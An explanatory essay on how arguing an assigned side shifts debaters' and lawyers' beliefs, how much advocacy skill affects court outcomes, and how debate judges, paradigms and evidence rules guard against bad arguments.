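The argument from role is weaker for debaters because they have no client who could suffer if they declined to argue a motion, so the case for debate has to rest on what it teaches. Lawyers also have a clearer answer to Murphy on sincerity than debaters do. Professional rules in England and the United States generally forbid advocates to give the court their personal opinion of the case, so a lawyer's speech is plainly not a statement of belief.

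James Boswell, a young lawyer, once asked Samuel Johnson whether pretending to care about a client's cause would make him less honest in ordinary life. Johnson thought not. He said that everyone knows lawyers are paid to do it, and that they behave as usual once they leave court, just as an acrobat paid to walk on his hands still walks on his feet the rest of the time.

### Measuring debaters' beliefs

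Debating tournaments are a good test of whether Johnson was right, because a draw decides who argues which side. If the two sides hold different beliefs shortly after the draw, the assignment must have caused the difference. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries, who argued 19 motions at four tournaments in the British Parliamentary format, two in person (in Munich and Rotterdam) and two online.

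The debaters filled in one survey after their 15 minutes of preparation, just before the first speech, and another when the debate ended. They gave the probability that factual statements related to the motion were true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the *other* debates on the same motion, which separates confidence in the side from confidence in themselves. They also divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

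People may exaggerate on a survey out of loyalty to their side, so the researchers paid for accuracy. A debater who reported a probability of r per cent won a cash prize with probability

w = 1 − (R − r/100)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater privately thinks a statement is 70% likely. Reporting 70 gives her a 79% chance of the prize. If she reports 90 because the statement would help her side, her chance falls to 75%. Whatever she believes, she does best by reporting it. The prize was €30 at the in-person tournaments, where the researchers paid out on one randomly chosen answer.

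Before the draw, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation they were about 7 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that would help its side. Each group also thought its own side more likely to win in other debates, with a gap of 6 points. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. These are distances between the two groups, so a typical debater moved only about half as far. The groups' donations hardly differed at this stage.

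Hearing the other side for an hour did not close the gap. After the debate, the two groups were 5 points apart on the facts and 8 points apart in confidence, and their donations now differed slightly too. None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. Schwardmann and colleagues also checked that the debaters had taken in the other side's arguments. At the online tournaments, the average number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

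The researchers asked about the facts again at the end of the online tournaments, on the second day. The gap was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates, even though most of the debaters had argued about something unrelated in between.

At the online tournaments, the researchers also tested whether more money would make people more careful, by letting some answers win €5 and others €50. The larger prize made no clear difference to factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was smaller with the larger prize, at about 5 points instead of 9, but this could easily have been chance. But even the larger prize gave debaters little reason to try harder. The researchers compared them with the adjudicators, who answered the same questions without a side to defend, and estimated that biased answers cost a debater about €2 on average when the prize was €50.

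Part of the explanation seems to be that debaters search unevenly for arguments. They came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then apparently judged the question as if they had looked equally hard for both. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, so there must be other causes.

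Debaters who had been competing for longer than the median showed less than half the gap of the others on factual questions, but they were just as biased about which side would win. It is hard to tell whether practice made them more careful or whether careful people stay in debating. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it, since adjudicators, who are mostly debaters themselves, predicted it and came close to its actual size on confidence.

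These effects are about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory experiments. They also varied widely by motion. On the motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, factual beliefs shifted more than three times as much as the average across motions, while on some other motions they hardly shifted.

### Law students, negotiators and experts

Moot court students spend much longer on one side than the debaters did. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) surveyed students at four American law schools after moot court competitions that had assigned them to one party. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had been given. Practising lawyers are overconfident about their cases too, but they often choose their clients, so they may have picked the side they already agreed with. The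 students were assigned their sides, which mostly rules out that explanation for them.

Eigen and Listokin also found that the more overconfident students argued less well, as rated by their legal writing instructors. This counts against the idea that advocates need to convince themselves in order to convince others. It doesn't show that overconfidence harmed the students' work, because a weak student may both write a poor brief and fail to see the strength of the other side. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored slightly higher when their existing beliefs happened to suit the side they drew, which points the other way, but the result was only marginally significant. The two findings may be compatible, since a debater can think the facts are on her side without thinking that she is bound to win. Researchers have begun to test whether belief affects how well AI debaters argue,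 by having them argue for and against answers that they appear to believe.

The moot students had typically worked on their cases for more than 30 hours over several weeks. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that the bias can arise within 40 minutes. In a class exercise at two leading American law schools, 391 students acted out a Supreme Court hearing in groups of three. One student represented the government, another a fund manager accused of insider trading, and the third played the judge. In most of the classes, they had 15 to 30 minutes to read the case and ten minutes to argue it. Spamann then asked the students who would win at the Supreme Court.

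About half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the fund manager. The students who played judges were in between, at 40%. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the predictions can't be checked against a ruling. But the roles were assigned more or less at random, and the two groups of advocates cannot both be right. In one class, where students had learned their roles five days earlier, the gap was about the same.

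The gap of 30 percentage points and the 7 points among debaters measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Spamann's figure counts students who switched from one answer to the other, and a student who was nearly undecided could switch after only a small change of mind. He points out that 70% of the students may not have been biased at all.

Spamann also tested whether a reminder could reduce the gap. In two of the six semesters, half the students read, before answering, that they had been advocates and that he now wanted their opinion as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points without it in the classes that had learned their roles on the day. A difference this small could be due to chance, but only about 50 advocates saw the reminder, so the experiment could also have missed a fairly large benefit.

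Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues had more success with negotiators. In their 1990s experiments, pairs of students read the same file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and tried to agree on a settlement, one as the injured rider and the other as the driver. They also guessed how much a real judge had awarded. In the first experiment, riders' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than drivers'.

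In a later experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle when the students learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. This suggests that most of the bias arises while people are reading, as they notice and remember what helps them. In a 1997 experiment, some students had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. A later replication of the basic experiment by Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner found about half the original bias, so there may also be less bias for this remedy to correct than it first appeared.

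The negotiators who listed weaknesses had to look for reasons why an objection might succeed, whereas most advocates, such as policy debaters preparing answers, look for reasons why it fails. These experiments didn't test the exercise on advocates arguing a point of law, so for lawyers and debaters it remains a promising idea, with better evidence behind it than a reminder to be neutral.

Even people whose job is to be neutral can lean towards the side that hired them. Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the files of the same offenders, and misled them into thinking that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. The experts used standard scales to rate how likely each offender was to be dangerous. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, especially on the scale that left more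 to their judgement. These experts had no speech to prepare and no reason to look for arguments, so believing they work for one side seems to be enough to sway some people's judgement.

### Returning to the dispute

Johnson was a little too optimistic. Most advocates probably do drop the role when they finish arguing, but some of what they argued stays with them for at least a day. The colleges that refused the China topic were right that arguing for recognition could make students more sympathetic to it. But they exaggerated the danger, since a shift of a few percentage points would not have turned an anti-communist into a communist, and students who argued against recognition would have moved the other way.

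Debaters turn out to be a bit more sincere than Murphy feared, but for a bad reason, because they start to believe whichever side they are assigned. His proposal wouldn't solve this. A student who picks a side and defends it all year would be looking for arguments for what she already thinks, and would probably become more certain of it. If self-persuasion cannot be avoided, it may do less harm when sides are assigned at random.

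Another result from the tournaments supports this. Schwardmann and colleagues found that before the debates, the factual beliefs of left-wing and right-wing debaters differed by about 4.6 percentage points in the direction of their politics. After the debates, the difference was only 1.4 points. Many of the debaters had just argued against their own political views, so this is roughly what Day and Muir would have hoped for. But the study had no comparison group that heard the same arguments without debating, so hearing the arguments may have narrowed the difference, rather than having to make them.

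The findings also count against the defenders' view that debaters stay detached. Within a single round, students become attached to their side and stay attached after hearing it attacked. Greene and Hicks described an ideal in which debaters separate what they say from what they believe, but in practice the separation is incomplete. The defence of switch-side debate therefore depends heavily on students arguing both sides. If arguing the negative in the afternoon undoes the effect of arguing the affirmative in the morning, the student might end up with a fairer view than someone who never debated.

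None of these studies shows that arguing both sides cancels the shift in belief, because Schwardmann's debaters argued each motion only once, as did Spamann's students. The two shifts may cancel out, or the side argued first may keep a lasting advantage, because students meet the opposing arguments only after they have learned to answer them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply at a policy debate tournament, where every team argues the same resolution from both sides. They would have to randomise which side each team argued first and ask its members about their beliefs after every round.

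For lawyers, who rarely get to switch sides, the practical harm comes outside the courtroom. The argument from role justifies a lawyer in presenting a case she doubts, but she also has to advise her client on whether to settle, which requires an accurate estimate of the chance of winning. If she has become convinced of a weak case, she may advise the client to fight on, and the client may lose.

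## How far can skill carry the weaker side?

That client's chances depend partly on how much a good lawyer can do with a weak case. Win records can overstate the skill of well-known lawyers, because clients with strong cases and plenty of money tend to hire them, and they can decline hopeless clients. The records can also understate a lawyer's skill if the people in the worst trouble spend the most on their defence. To separate the lawyer's effect from the strength of the case, researchers look for courts that assign cases more or less at random.

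### Defence lawyers assigned by rotation

In April 1993, court staff in Philadelphia began sending every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a nonprofit organisation of public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the two groups in cases from 1994 to 2005.

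Of the 2,677 defendants assigned to appointed lawyers in the log, 26.2% received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of the 480 assigned to public defenders. But many defendants changed lawyers early on, because of conflicts of interest or because they found the money to hire their own. By their arraignment in the municipal court, only 59.2% of those assigned to public defenders had one, as did 15.5% of those assigned to appointed lawyers. The assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants (59.2 − 15.5). If it affected sentences in no other way, the whole gap of 6.7 percentage points came from that 44%, which implies a difference of about 15 points among them (6.7 ÷ 0.44). After adjusting for criminal records and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimated that having a public defender cut these defendants' chance of a life sentence by 16 points, or 62%.

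They also estimated that public defenders cut the murder conviction rate by 19%, but this result is less certain. It is not statistically significant without the adjustments, or after a correction for the number of outcomes they tested. About 80% of defendants in each group were found guilty of something.

So the public defenders mostly made their clients' losses less severe. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty to at least some of the charges, and Anderson and Heaton think many of them avoided a life sentence by admitting to a lesser crime. A debater does much the same thing by conceding the harms and arguing over the remedy.

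The comparison between Defender Association lawyers and appointed lawyers also doesn't isolate skill, because the two groups had different resources. The Defender Association gave each case two salaried lawyers and at least one investigator, while appointed lawyers worked for low pay and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. Judges and lawyers in Philadelphia told Anderson and Heaton that the appointed lawyers prepared less.

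The study also shows that selection can hide much of a lawyer's effect. When Anderson and Heaton analysed the same cases in the conventional way, adjusting for defendants' records and charges but not for how they got their lawyers, the effect on life sentences shrank from 16 points to 5, and the effect on murder convictions disappeared. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov avoided this problem by comparing people in San Francisco who were charged in the same case. Those with public defenders were 22% less likely to go to prison than their co-defendants with appointed lawyers.

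Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, compared lawyers who had the same employer and similar resources. The public defender's office in Las Vegas assigned its lawyers to hearing dates before anyone knew which cases would come up. Across 11,866 felony cases and 76 lawyers, 39% of defendants were sent to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile than for clients of one at the 10th.

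Some of that gap is luck. Even if all 76 lawyers had been equally good, chance over about 156 cases each would have put the 10th and 90th percentiles roughly 10 points apart. The squares of the gap due to luck and the real gap add up to roughly the square of the observed gap (10² + 10² ≈ 14²), so the real gap was probably about 10 points too. Abrams and Yoon also tested this and found that luck cannot explain all of the variation.

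Their figures for sentence length are harder to use. The difference between the same two lawyers is 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 months in the results section. The smaller number is also their estimate of the effect of ten more years of experience, so they may have copied the wrong figure into the introduction. In a later paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), they found that knowing who the lawyer was doubled the share of the variation in sentences they could explain. That share was small to begin with, though; in the 2007 article, the case and the lawyer's background together explained only about a tenth of the variation.

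In a newer study, *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) followed 180 appointed lawyers in the county around Austin, Texas, where a rotating alphabetical list allocates misdemeanour cases. To correct directly for luck, they adjusted each lawyer's record towards the average, with the largest adjustments for lawyers who had handled few cases. Prosecutors or courts dropped 53% of the 20,895 charges, and a charge was 6 percentage points more likely to be dropped with a lawyer at the 90th percentile than with one at the 10th. A lawyer one standard deviation better than another reduced the chance of a jail sentence only slightly, by less than one percentage point from an average of 33%.

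Good lawyers are hard to identify from their CVs. In Las Vegas, experienced lawyers got shorter sentences for their clients, but law school rank made no clear difference. In Austin, the better lawyers had less experience and were less likely to have gone to a top-20 law school. Experienced lawyers who still take appointed misdemeanour work may not be typical of experienced lawyers.

### Defending a ruling that nobody wants

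The US Supreme Court sometimes assigns a lawyer to argue a position that, unlike a criminal defence, has no client behind it. If neither party will defend the lower court's ruling, the justices can invite an outside lawyer to defend it as an *amicus curiae*, or "friend of the court".

Goldman (2011), in *Should the Supreme Court Stop Inviting Amici Curiae*, counted 43 of these invitations since 1954. Usually, the side that won in the lower court had stopped defending its victory. In Pepper v. United States, for example, the Justice Department had persuaded an appeals court that a judge resentencing a prisoner could not consider his good behaviour since the first sentence. The department then switched to the prisoner's side, as SCOTUSblog reported before the hearing. The Supreme Court invited Adam Ciongoli to defend the ruling, and in 2011 it decided against him. In other cases, the lower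 court had decided a point that neither party had raised, the Supreme Court had raised a new question, or the winner did not appear.

The first invited advocate was Erwin Griswold, the dean of Harvard Law School. In 1954 a married couple from New York wanted a divorce in the Virgin Islands, where the law was looser, and both spouses asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling that had refused it. Griswold defended the ruling and won by five votes to three.

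His successors have lost far more often than they have won, according to Empirical SCOTUS's *The Invitation List* (2018), a blogger's count of 51 invitations to defend the lower court's decision. On average, seven justices were in the majority, so most of these cases weren't close. The count relied on a search for one standard phrase, so it may have missed invitations worded differently.

*To Decide or Not to Decide, That is the Question* (Morrison, 2021) sorts the cases by subject. In seven of the cases it discusses, the invited advocate argued that a court lacked jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the case. The advocate lost all of these except an immigration case in 1968.

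Bad lawyering is an unlikely explanation. Goldman calls the invited advocates' work "superb", and just over half of those he counted had clerked for Supreme Court justices. They also had good reason to try hard. Katherine Shaw, a law professor who published a study of the practice in 2016, told The New York Times that an invitation brings prestige and can be lucrative later.

But the cases are far from a random sample. The Supreme Court overturns roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so anyone defending one starts at a disadvantage. An invited advocate also argues against both parties. One of them is often the federal government, whose lawyers win more often than almost anyone else before the Court. If the government has stopped defending a ruling in its favour, there is a fair chance the ruling was wrong.

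Selection can also favor the invited advocate. As Morrison notes, the justices could refuse the case or reverse the ruling without a hearing. They may do this with the weakest rulings and invite an advocate only when they think there is a case for the ruling. Some abandoned positions are also strong. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration changed policy and stopped defending the tax authority's refusal to give tax exemptions to racially discriminatory schools. William Coleman, a civil rights lawyer, defended the refusal at the Court's invitation and won by eight votes to one.

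These cases suggest that excellent advocacy seldom wins when the justices are inclined to reject the position. They can't show how much it helps, because we can't compare the outcomes with those of the same cases argued badly.

### A justice's grades

At a 2009 hearing about lawyers' fees, Chief Justice John Roberts said he did not understand how a lawyer could get an extraordinary result, because the result is presumably whatever the law requires. Roberts had been an invited advocate twenty years earlier, and his side won unanimously.

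Political scientists have tested his view with the notes of Harry Blackmun, a justice from 1970 to 1994, who graded the lawyers as they argued. In *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006) compared these grades with the justices' votes. The justices were much more likely to vote for a side if its lawyer had a better grade than the opposing lawyer, even after allowing for the justices' ideology.

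One objection is that Blackmun may have given high grades to lawyers he agreed with. Johnson and his colleagues replied that the grades were not just a product of his politics, and that they tended to be higher for lawyers with better credentials. This addresses political agreement but not agreement on the law. A lawyer with the better legal argument has an easier time answering questions and will probably sound more impressive. Blackmun could therefore have graded the performance honestly and still have been measuring the strength of the case. If so, the other justices would have voted for the stronger case whoever presented it.

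Knowing the judge may help more reliably than eloquence. *The Influence of Personalized Knowledge at the Supreme Court* (Black and Owens, 2021) covers forty years of votes and finds that a lawyer who once clerked for a justice was 16% more likely to win that justice's vote than a similar lawyer who had never been a clerk. Former clerks had no such advantage with the other justices, though they should have had one if they were simply better lawyers.

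### Sides and speaking order in tournaments

A debate tournament is closer to an experiment, because it assigns sides by draw and holds many debates on the same question. Sachin Shah (2019), in *A Statistical Analysis of Side-Bias on the 2019 January-February Lincoln-Douglas Debate Topic*, also looked at earlier topics, using results from 93 American tournaments. The negative won about 53% of the ballots and about 55% of the upsets, in which a lower-rated debater beat a higher-rated one. The pattern held over six topics, so Shah suspected that the format caused it. One possible cause is that the affirmative has only four minutes to answer a seven-minute speech.

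A debater who is only slightly better than her opponent can expect to win from the worse side when the other side's advantage is this small. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, a 53% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 20 points. A gap of 200 points, which is common between opponents at an open tournament, gives the stronger player about a 76% chance.

Individual motions can be much more lopsided than the average. Before a tournament, the chief adjudicators usually sketch the arguments for every position and discard a motion if one side has too little to say. Afterwards, in a two-team format, they can count the wins for each side and calculate how often a balanced motion would produce a split at least as uneven. This would happen about 6% of the time for 60 wins to 40, but about half the time for 12 wins to 8, so the results of a small tournament provide very little evidence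 about whether its motions were balanced.

British Parliamentary debates need a different measure of balance because the judges rank four teams. First place earns three points, second two, third one and last none, so each position should average 1.5 on a balanced motion. In a round with 100 rooms, chance typically moves a position's average by about 0.11. An average of 1.4 for the opening Government team could easily be chance, but 1.2 would be hard to explain that way. Debaters often consider opening Government the hardest position because the team has to build its case before hearing anyone else. Closing teams hear more of the debate before they speak, but may find that the opening team on their side has already used their best arguments.

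A perfect score on these tests would not mean that both sides had equally good arguments, because judges may give extra credit to a team that copes well with a difficult side, which would make a lopsided motion look fair. Organisers also try to weed out motions that one side can hardly defend, so tournament results provide little evidence of how often a brilliant team could win from that side.

### When nobody knows the right answer

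The criminal cases show most clearly how much depends on the advocate. The type of lawyer decided whether a defendant got a life sentence in about 16 of every 100 murder cases in Philadelphia. Having a strong rather than a weak lawyer decided about 10 in 100 jail or prison sentences in Las Vegas, and 6 in 100 dismissals in Austin. There is no comparable figure for the Supreme Court. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, the assigned side makes a difference of only about three points either way, so most of the result depends on the debaters, the judge and luck.

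These numbers also put a floor under the number of mistakes. If a defendant would get life with one lawyer and a shorter sentence with another, at most one of those sentences can be right. With a gap of 16 points, the error rates for the two types of lawyer must add up to at least 16%, so at least one type must be getting the wrong result in 8% of cases or more. (This assumes that each case has one right sentence, which a judge with some discretion might dispute.)

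The studies can't show which lawyers are responsible for the mistakes. The public defenders in Philadelphia may have saved people from sentences they didn't deserve, or they may have won murderers sentences that were too light. David Lat, a former litigator, writes in *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can’t Win Them All* that the side that deserves to win usually does. He may be right, but we can't confirm it from court records. Measuring how often skilled advocates win when they're wrong requires experiments with known answers, like those in which dishonest experts sometimes persuaded a judge to choose the wrong answer.

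## How do debate and moot court judges guard against bad arguments?

Debate judges usually have no known answer to check a speech against, and few are experts on the motion. They rely on the opposing team to expose bad arguments and focus on accurately recording who answered what. This works well as long as the opponents have the time and knowledge to reply.

### From notes to a decision

Judges take notes on a "flow", a sheet with a column for each speech. They write each argument down as they hear it and put the reply beside it in the next column, so that a row shows what happened to one argument. Part of the flow for a debate on free buses, cut down to four speeches, might look like this:

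| Affirmative | Negative | Affirmative reply | Negative reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares keep poor people from jobs | Free passes for the poor would cost less | Many who qualify never apply | |
| Free travel takes cars off the road | Drivers care about speed, not fares | | Drivers still won't switch |
| | The council will cut services | A tax on employers will replace the fares | The tax would do more good buying extra buses |

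By convention, judges accept an argument that nobody answers. The affirmative never answered the point about drivers, so the judge accepts that free fares won't reduce traffic, even if she privately thinks they might. She also accepts that free passes would miss many poor people, because the negative didn't answer that point. Debaters who ignored an argument sometimes protest that the debate moved on from it. WUDC tells judges to reject this excuse, since the argument is still as true in the debate as when the speaker made it.

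An unanswered argument is only as strong as the reasons given for it. Most judges would ignore "the sky is blue, so vote affirmative" even if no one replied.

The convention would be unfair if debaters could save new arguments for the end. If the last speaker warned that free buses would be overcrowded, nobody could respond, so the judge would ignore the point. WUDC forbids new arguments from the final Opposition speaker, even though it admits they could often be very persuasive.

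In British Parliamentary debate, some teams get little or no chance to answer each other, because the opening teams have finished speaking before the closing teams start. The judges then have to estimate how well an argument would have withstood rebuttal. WUDC calls this a last resort, because the judges are doing some of the debaters' work for them.

Finally, the judge compares the arguments that remain. In the bus debate, free fares would reach some poor people whom the passes would miss, but the tax that pays for free fares could buy extra buses instead. If the debaters explained which matters more, the judge decides whose explanation was better.

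Under the rules of the National Debate Tournament (2025), judges in the preliminary rounds must name a single winner on a written ballot within 2 hours and 45 minutes of the official start time. If a judge is late, a coin toss decides that judge's vote. Judges normally explain their decisions too. A good explanation identifies the arguments that settled the debate, so debaters and coaches can see whether the judge missed a reply or relied on something nobody said.

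### Rival views of the judge's job

A flow records which arguments survived, but not how much a team has to prove, and American judges have never agreed on that. *Forensics as Scholarship* (Goodnight and Mitchell, 2008) recounts that tournament debating first produced a model based on the stock issues and then several competing "paradigms", or judging philosophies. *CX Judge Adaptation* (Edwards, 2019), a guide for Texas high school debaters, describes six of them and gives Edwards's opinion of which side each one helps.

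A stock issues judge requires the affirmative to prove every stock issue, from harms to topicality. This stops a team from winning with a moving account of poverty and no evidence that free buses would reduce it. But it also lets the negative win by quibbling over one issue, for example by showing that the council is already planning a small free-travel scheme, even if the affirmative's plan would clearly do more good. Edwards thinks the stock issues view helps the negative.

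Policymaker judges ask instead whether the plan would do more good than harm, as a legislator might. According to *Changing the Game?*, an article on the history of judging, this approach developed as negative teams began asking judges to weigh the plan against the existing system or a counterplan. Policymaker judges give little weight to quibbles, but they can give a great deal to a remote catastrophe, because a one-in-10,000 chance of a war that kills a billion people amounts to an expected 100,000 deaths. On paper, that outweighs a plan certain to save 50,000 lives. Debaters have noticed this, and Rusk and Razzak concede in *In Defense of Debate* that their fellow debaters claim everything leads to nuclear war.

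Some judges go further and count only "offense", meaning reasons to prefer one's own side. Edwards warns that the negative can hardly ever win in front of these judges just by casting doubt on the affirmative's claims. However badly the negative damages the case for free buses, some small chance of a benefit remains, so even a flimsy plan wins if the negative hasn't shown that it would do harm.

A hypothesis-testing judge treats the resolution as a scientific claim that has to survive every test. This makes it harder for an affirmative team to prove a general claim from one convenient example. But the tests don't have to be consistent with one another, so the negative team can argue both that free buses would be empty and that they would be overcrowded.

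Blank slate (or *tabula rasa*) judges try to bring no view of their own, and let the debaters argue about how to decide the debate as well as about the resolution. "Game player" judges are similar, and treat only the speaking order and time limits as fixed. Both kinds of judge guard well against a team that tries to win by flattering the judge's politics, but they offer very little protection against a false claim that the other team forgets to deny.

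In British Parliamentary debate, judges imagine an "ordinary intelligent voter" who reads newspapers in depth but not specialist journals, and has no settled opinion on the motion. WUDC's manual says that this voter isn't fooled by sophistry or fallacies, so a judge can't excuse a vote for rabble-rousing by saying that an ordinary voter would have fallen for it. She should also ignore jargon that the speaker doesn't explain, even if she understands it, because terms like "Laffer curve" are, as the manual points out, just clever-sounding noises to most people.

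This standard is weakest against a plausible falsehood on a specialist subject. The voter knows that Russia is a major oil producer, but not how Iraqi troops were moving in a particular month. A speaker who gets the troop movements wrong will probably get away with it unless an opponent knows better, and opponents who had 15 minutes to prepare may not. These details come from an older edition of the manual, which WUDC overhauled in 2021 and the organisers in Sofia updated again. The WSDC, the world championship for school teams, also asks its judges to decide as the ordinary intelligent voter would.

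### Speed and trick arguments

If unanswered arguments stand, a team can gain by making more arguments than its opponents can answer. The fastest American policy debaters speak at more than 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of conversation. The order of speeches adds to the problem, because in high school policy debate the affirmative has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of negative speeches. If the negative makes an argument every 30 seconds, the affirmative has less than 12 seconds to answer each of the 26.

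Speaking faster helps both teams, but the affirmative has to answer everything that could lose it the debate, while the negative can wait to see which argument gets a poor answer and then devote its last speech to that one. The negative's arguments therefore don't need to be good when it first makes them. A team that refuses on principle to speak fast will leave more arguments unanswered and lose, so fast speaking spreads.

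At this speed, few people ask whether a claim is true. In *The Pedagogy and Politics of Solipsism*, Frank attacks treating debate purely as a game and quotes a worried supporter of debate leagues for city schools, who saw students learning "the cascade of factual errors and conceptual inconsistencies which pass unchallenged" because the speeches sounded sophisticated.

Debaters exploit the same convention more deliberately with trick arguments, which are especially associated with the national circuit in Lincoln-Douglas debate. A debater might, for example, hide among her definitions the claim that anyone who denies the resolution admits that it has a meaning, and so concedes that it is true. This is nonsense, but it takes only five seconds to say. If her opponent misses it, she can announce in her last speech that he has conceded the debate, and a strict blank slate judge has to agree.

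Torges (2017), in *Is the ideal judge a blank slate?*, explains why judging as a blank slate goes wrong. Suppose a team says that ending compulsory schooling would cause a nuclear war. A blank slate judge fully believes the claim until someone disputes it, so the other team has to waste time denying it. A judge who stays neutral until she hears reasons does hardly better, because she treats nuclear war as a 50% risk. Torges thinks she should start with an honest estimate, which here is close to zero, and adjust it as the speakers give reasons. If they argue that worse schooling makes voters more likely to elect a dangerous demagogue, who is slightly more likely to start a war, she should raise her estimate, but only a little.

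Some arguments do harm beyond their effect on who wins. Victory Briefs' *Nobody Knows the Trouble I See* describes judges telling young women that moral theories that don't rule out rape are acceptable in a debate, and says that women and students of colour leave debate because of treatment like this. The opposing student is unlikely to see a judge's acceptance of such a theory as neutral, though the judge may.

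### How much should judges step in?

Some competitions try to discourage speed and tricks by changing the audience that debaters must persuade. The Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge's Handbook* for its high school series tells judges to think like the average American voter and warns that debaters may lose points for heavy jargon. The foundation's *Ronald Reagan Debate Series Ballot* (2025) also asks for a reasonable pace and no debate theory. But debaters can tailor their speeches to any new criterion, including the ballot's marks for speaking like Ronald Reagan.

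Lay judges have their own weaknesses. In *Judge Adaptation from a Debater's Perspective*, Eichenberg, then a college debater, complains that few of them can keep a proper flow (notes that track each argument), and that one may vote for the better presentation and another for the team that confused them less. She wanted to give lay judges basic training and a clear criterion for deciding the winner.

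Another remedy is to disclose arguments in advance so that they don't surprise opponents. The National Debate Tournament expects information on every team's opening arguments to be on a shared website, the college caselist, before the third round. An affirmative team can still announce a new case, but opponents are likely to have prepared an answer to a trick that has already won once. Disclosure helps more against old tricks than against a large number of arguments.

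The main objection to judges using their own knowledge is that it comes mixed with their opinions. *Judges' Guideline* (Schut, 2007) gives the example of a judge who opposes the death penalty and hears a debate on bringing it back. She can't vote against the side proposing it merely because it failed to persuade her, since that side could then never win in front of her. A judge who steps in will probably also do so unevenly, because people find mistakes more easily in arguments they dislike. And when a judge relies on a fact that nobody mentioned, the debaters can't correct her if she has it wrong.

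These are stronger reasons for judges not to invent rebuttals than for them to believe nonsense. WUDC compromises by having judges give little credit to a claim that no informed person would accept, while warning speakers not to expect the judge to refute it for them. If a team builds its whole case on an implausible claim, the other side still needs to say what is wrong with it. Torges would give judges more freedom to discount a claim, although he is unsure whether they should use all their own knowledge or only what an average informed citizen knows. If they used all their knowledge, the result of a debate about medicine could depend on whether one of the judges was a doctor.

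### Rules about evidence

Restraint is safest when the judge can at least trust the quotations. American leagues therefore punish misquotation much more severely than bad reasoning. Under the NSDA's rules, a debater who adds or removes words in a way that changes an author's conclusion, for example by deleting "not", loses the debate and is disqualified from the tournament. The same penalty usually applies to a debater who can't produce the source. A debater loses the debate for "clipping", which means claiming to have read a whole passage aloud after skipping parts of it, or for presenting a view as the author's own when the author described it only to reject it.

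A debater who formally alleges distortion, missing evidence or clipping during a round stops the debate. The judge then examines the evidence, and if there was no violation, the accuser loses. This discourages frivolous accusations, but it also makes the decision to accuse depend on the debater's chance of winning. If she cares only about the result and has a 90% chance of winning, she should accuse only when she is more than 90% sure of the violation, whereas if she is about to lose anyway, she can accuse on a faint suspicion.

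At the National Debate Tournament, each judge first decides separately whether a team distorted or falsified evidence. A judge who finds that it did gives the team a loss and the speaker zero points. Once the ballots are in, the judges confer, and if at least two of them agree, a committee can bar the team from the knockout rounds, however good its record. The rules also address speed by forbidding debaters from deliberately reading a quotation so unclearly that nobody can tell which parts they read.

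Leagues have started to adapt these rules to AI. The *Summary of Rule and Ballot Changes for the 2026-2027 Season* (2026), from the Christian debate league NCFCA, adds AI-generated information to the list of things that don't count as publicly available. This means a student can't cite a chatbot's answer as a source that opponents could look up.

None of these rules stops a debater from quoting an unreliable author accurately, or choosing the one study out of ten that supports her side. Judges still depend on opponents to catch these problems, especially in British Parliamentary debate, where speakers work mostly from memory and there is usually no document to check.

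### Choosing the judges

Tournaments also try to control who judges. Some train their judges, and WUDC's *Training Resources* include a five-part course for newcomers. Some organisers also test judges and ask teams for feedback on them, so they can put the best judges in charge of panels.

The National Debate Tournament gives teams much of the say in who judges them. Judges declare their conflicts of interest, which include having coached or competed for a school in the last four academic years, and the rules advise them not to bet on the results. Teams rank the judges, and a "mutual preference" system favours those acceptable to both sides. For the later knockout rounds, each team can reject at least 20 judges. The organisers then propose nine for a debate, each coach approves at least seven, and the final panel has five or more.

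Letting both teams help choose the judges makes it hard for either to get a friendly one, but it does much less to check habits that both teams share. Two teams that speak fast will both prefer judges who can follow them, so an outsider who can't is unlikely to be on the panel. Corbit (2017), in a dissertation on college judging, reports that many scholars think debate now excludes people outside its own community. Letting competitors choose their judges probably contributes to that.

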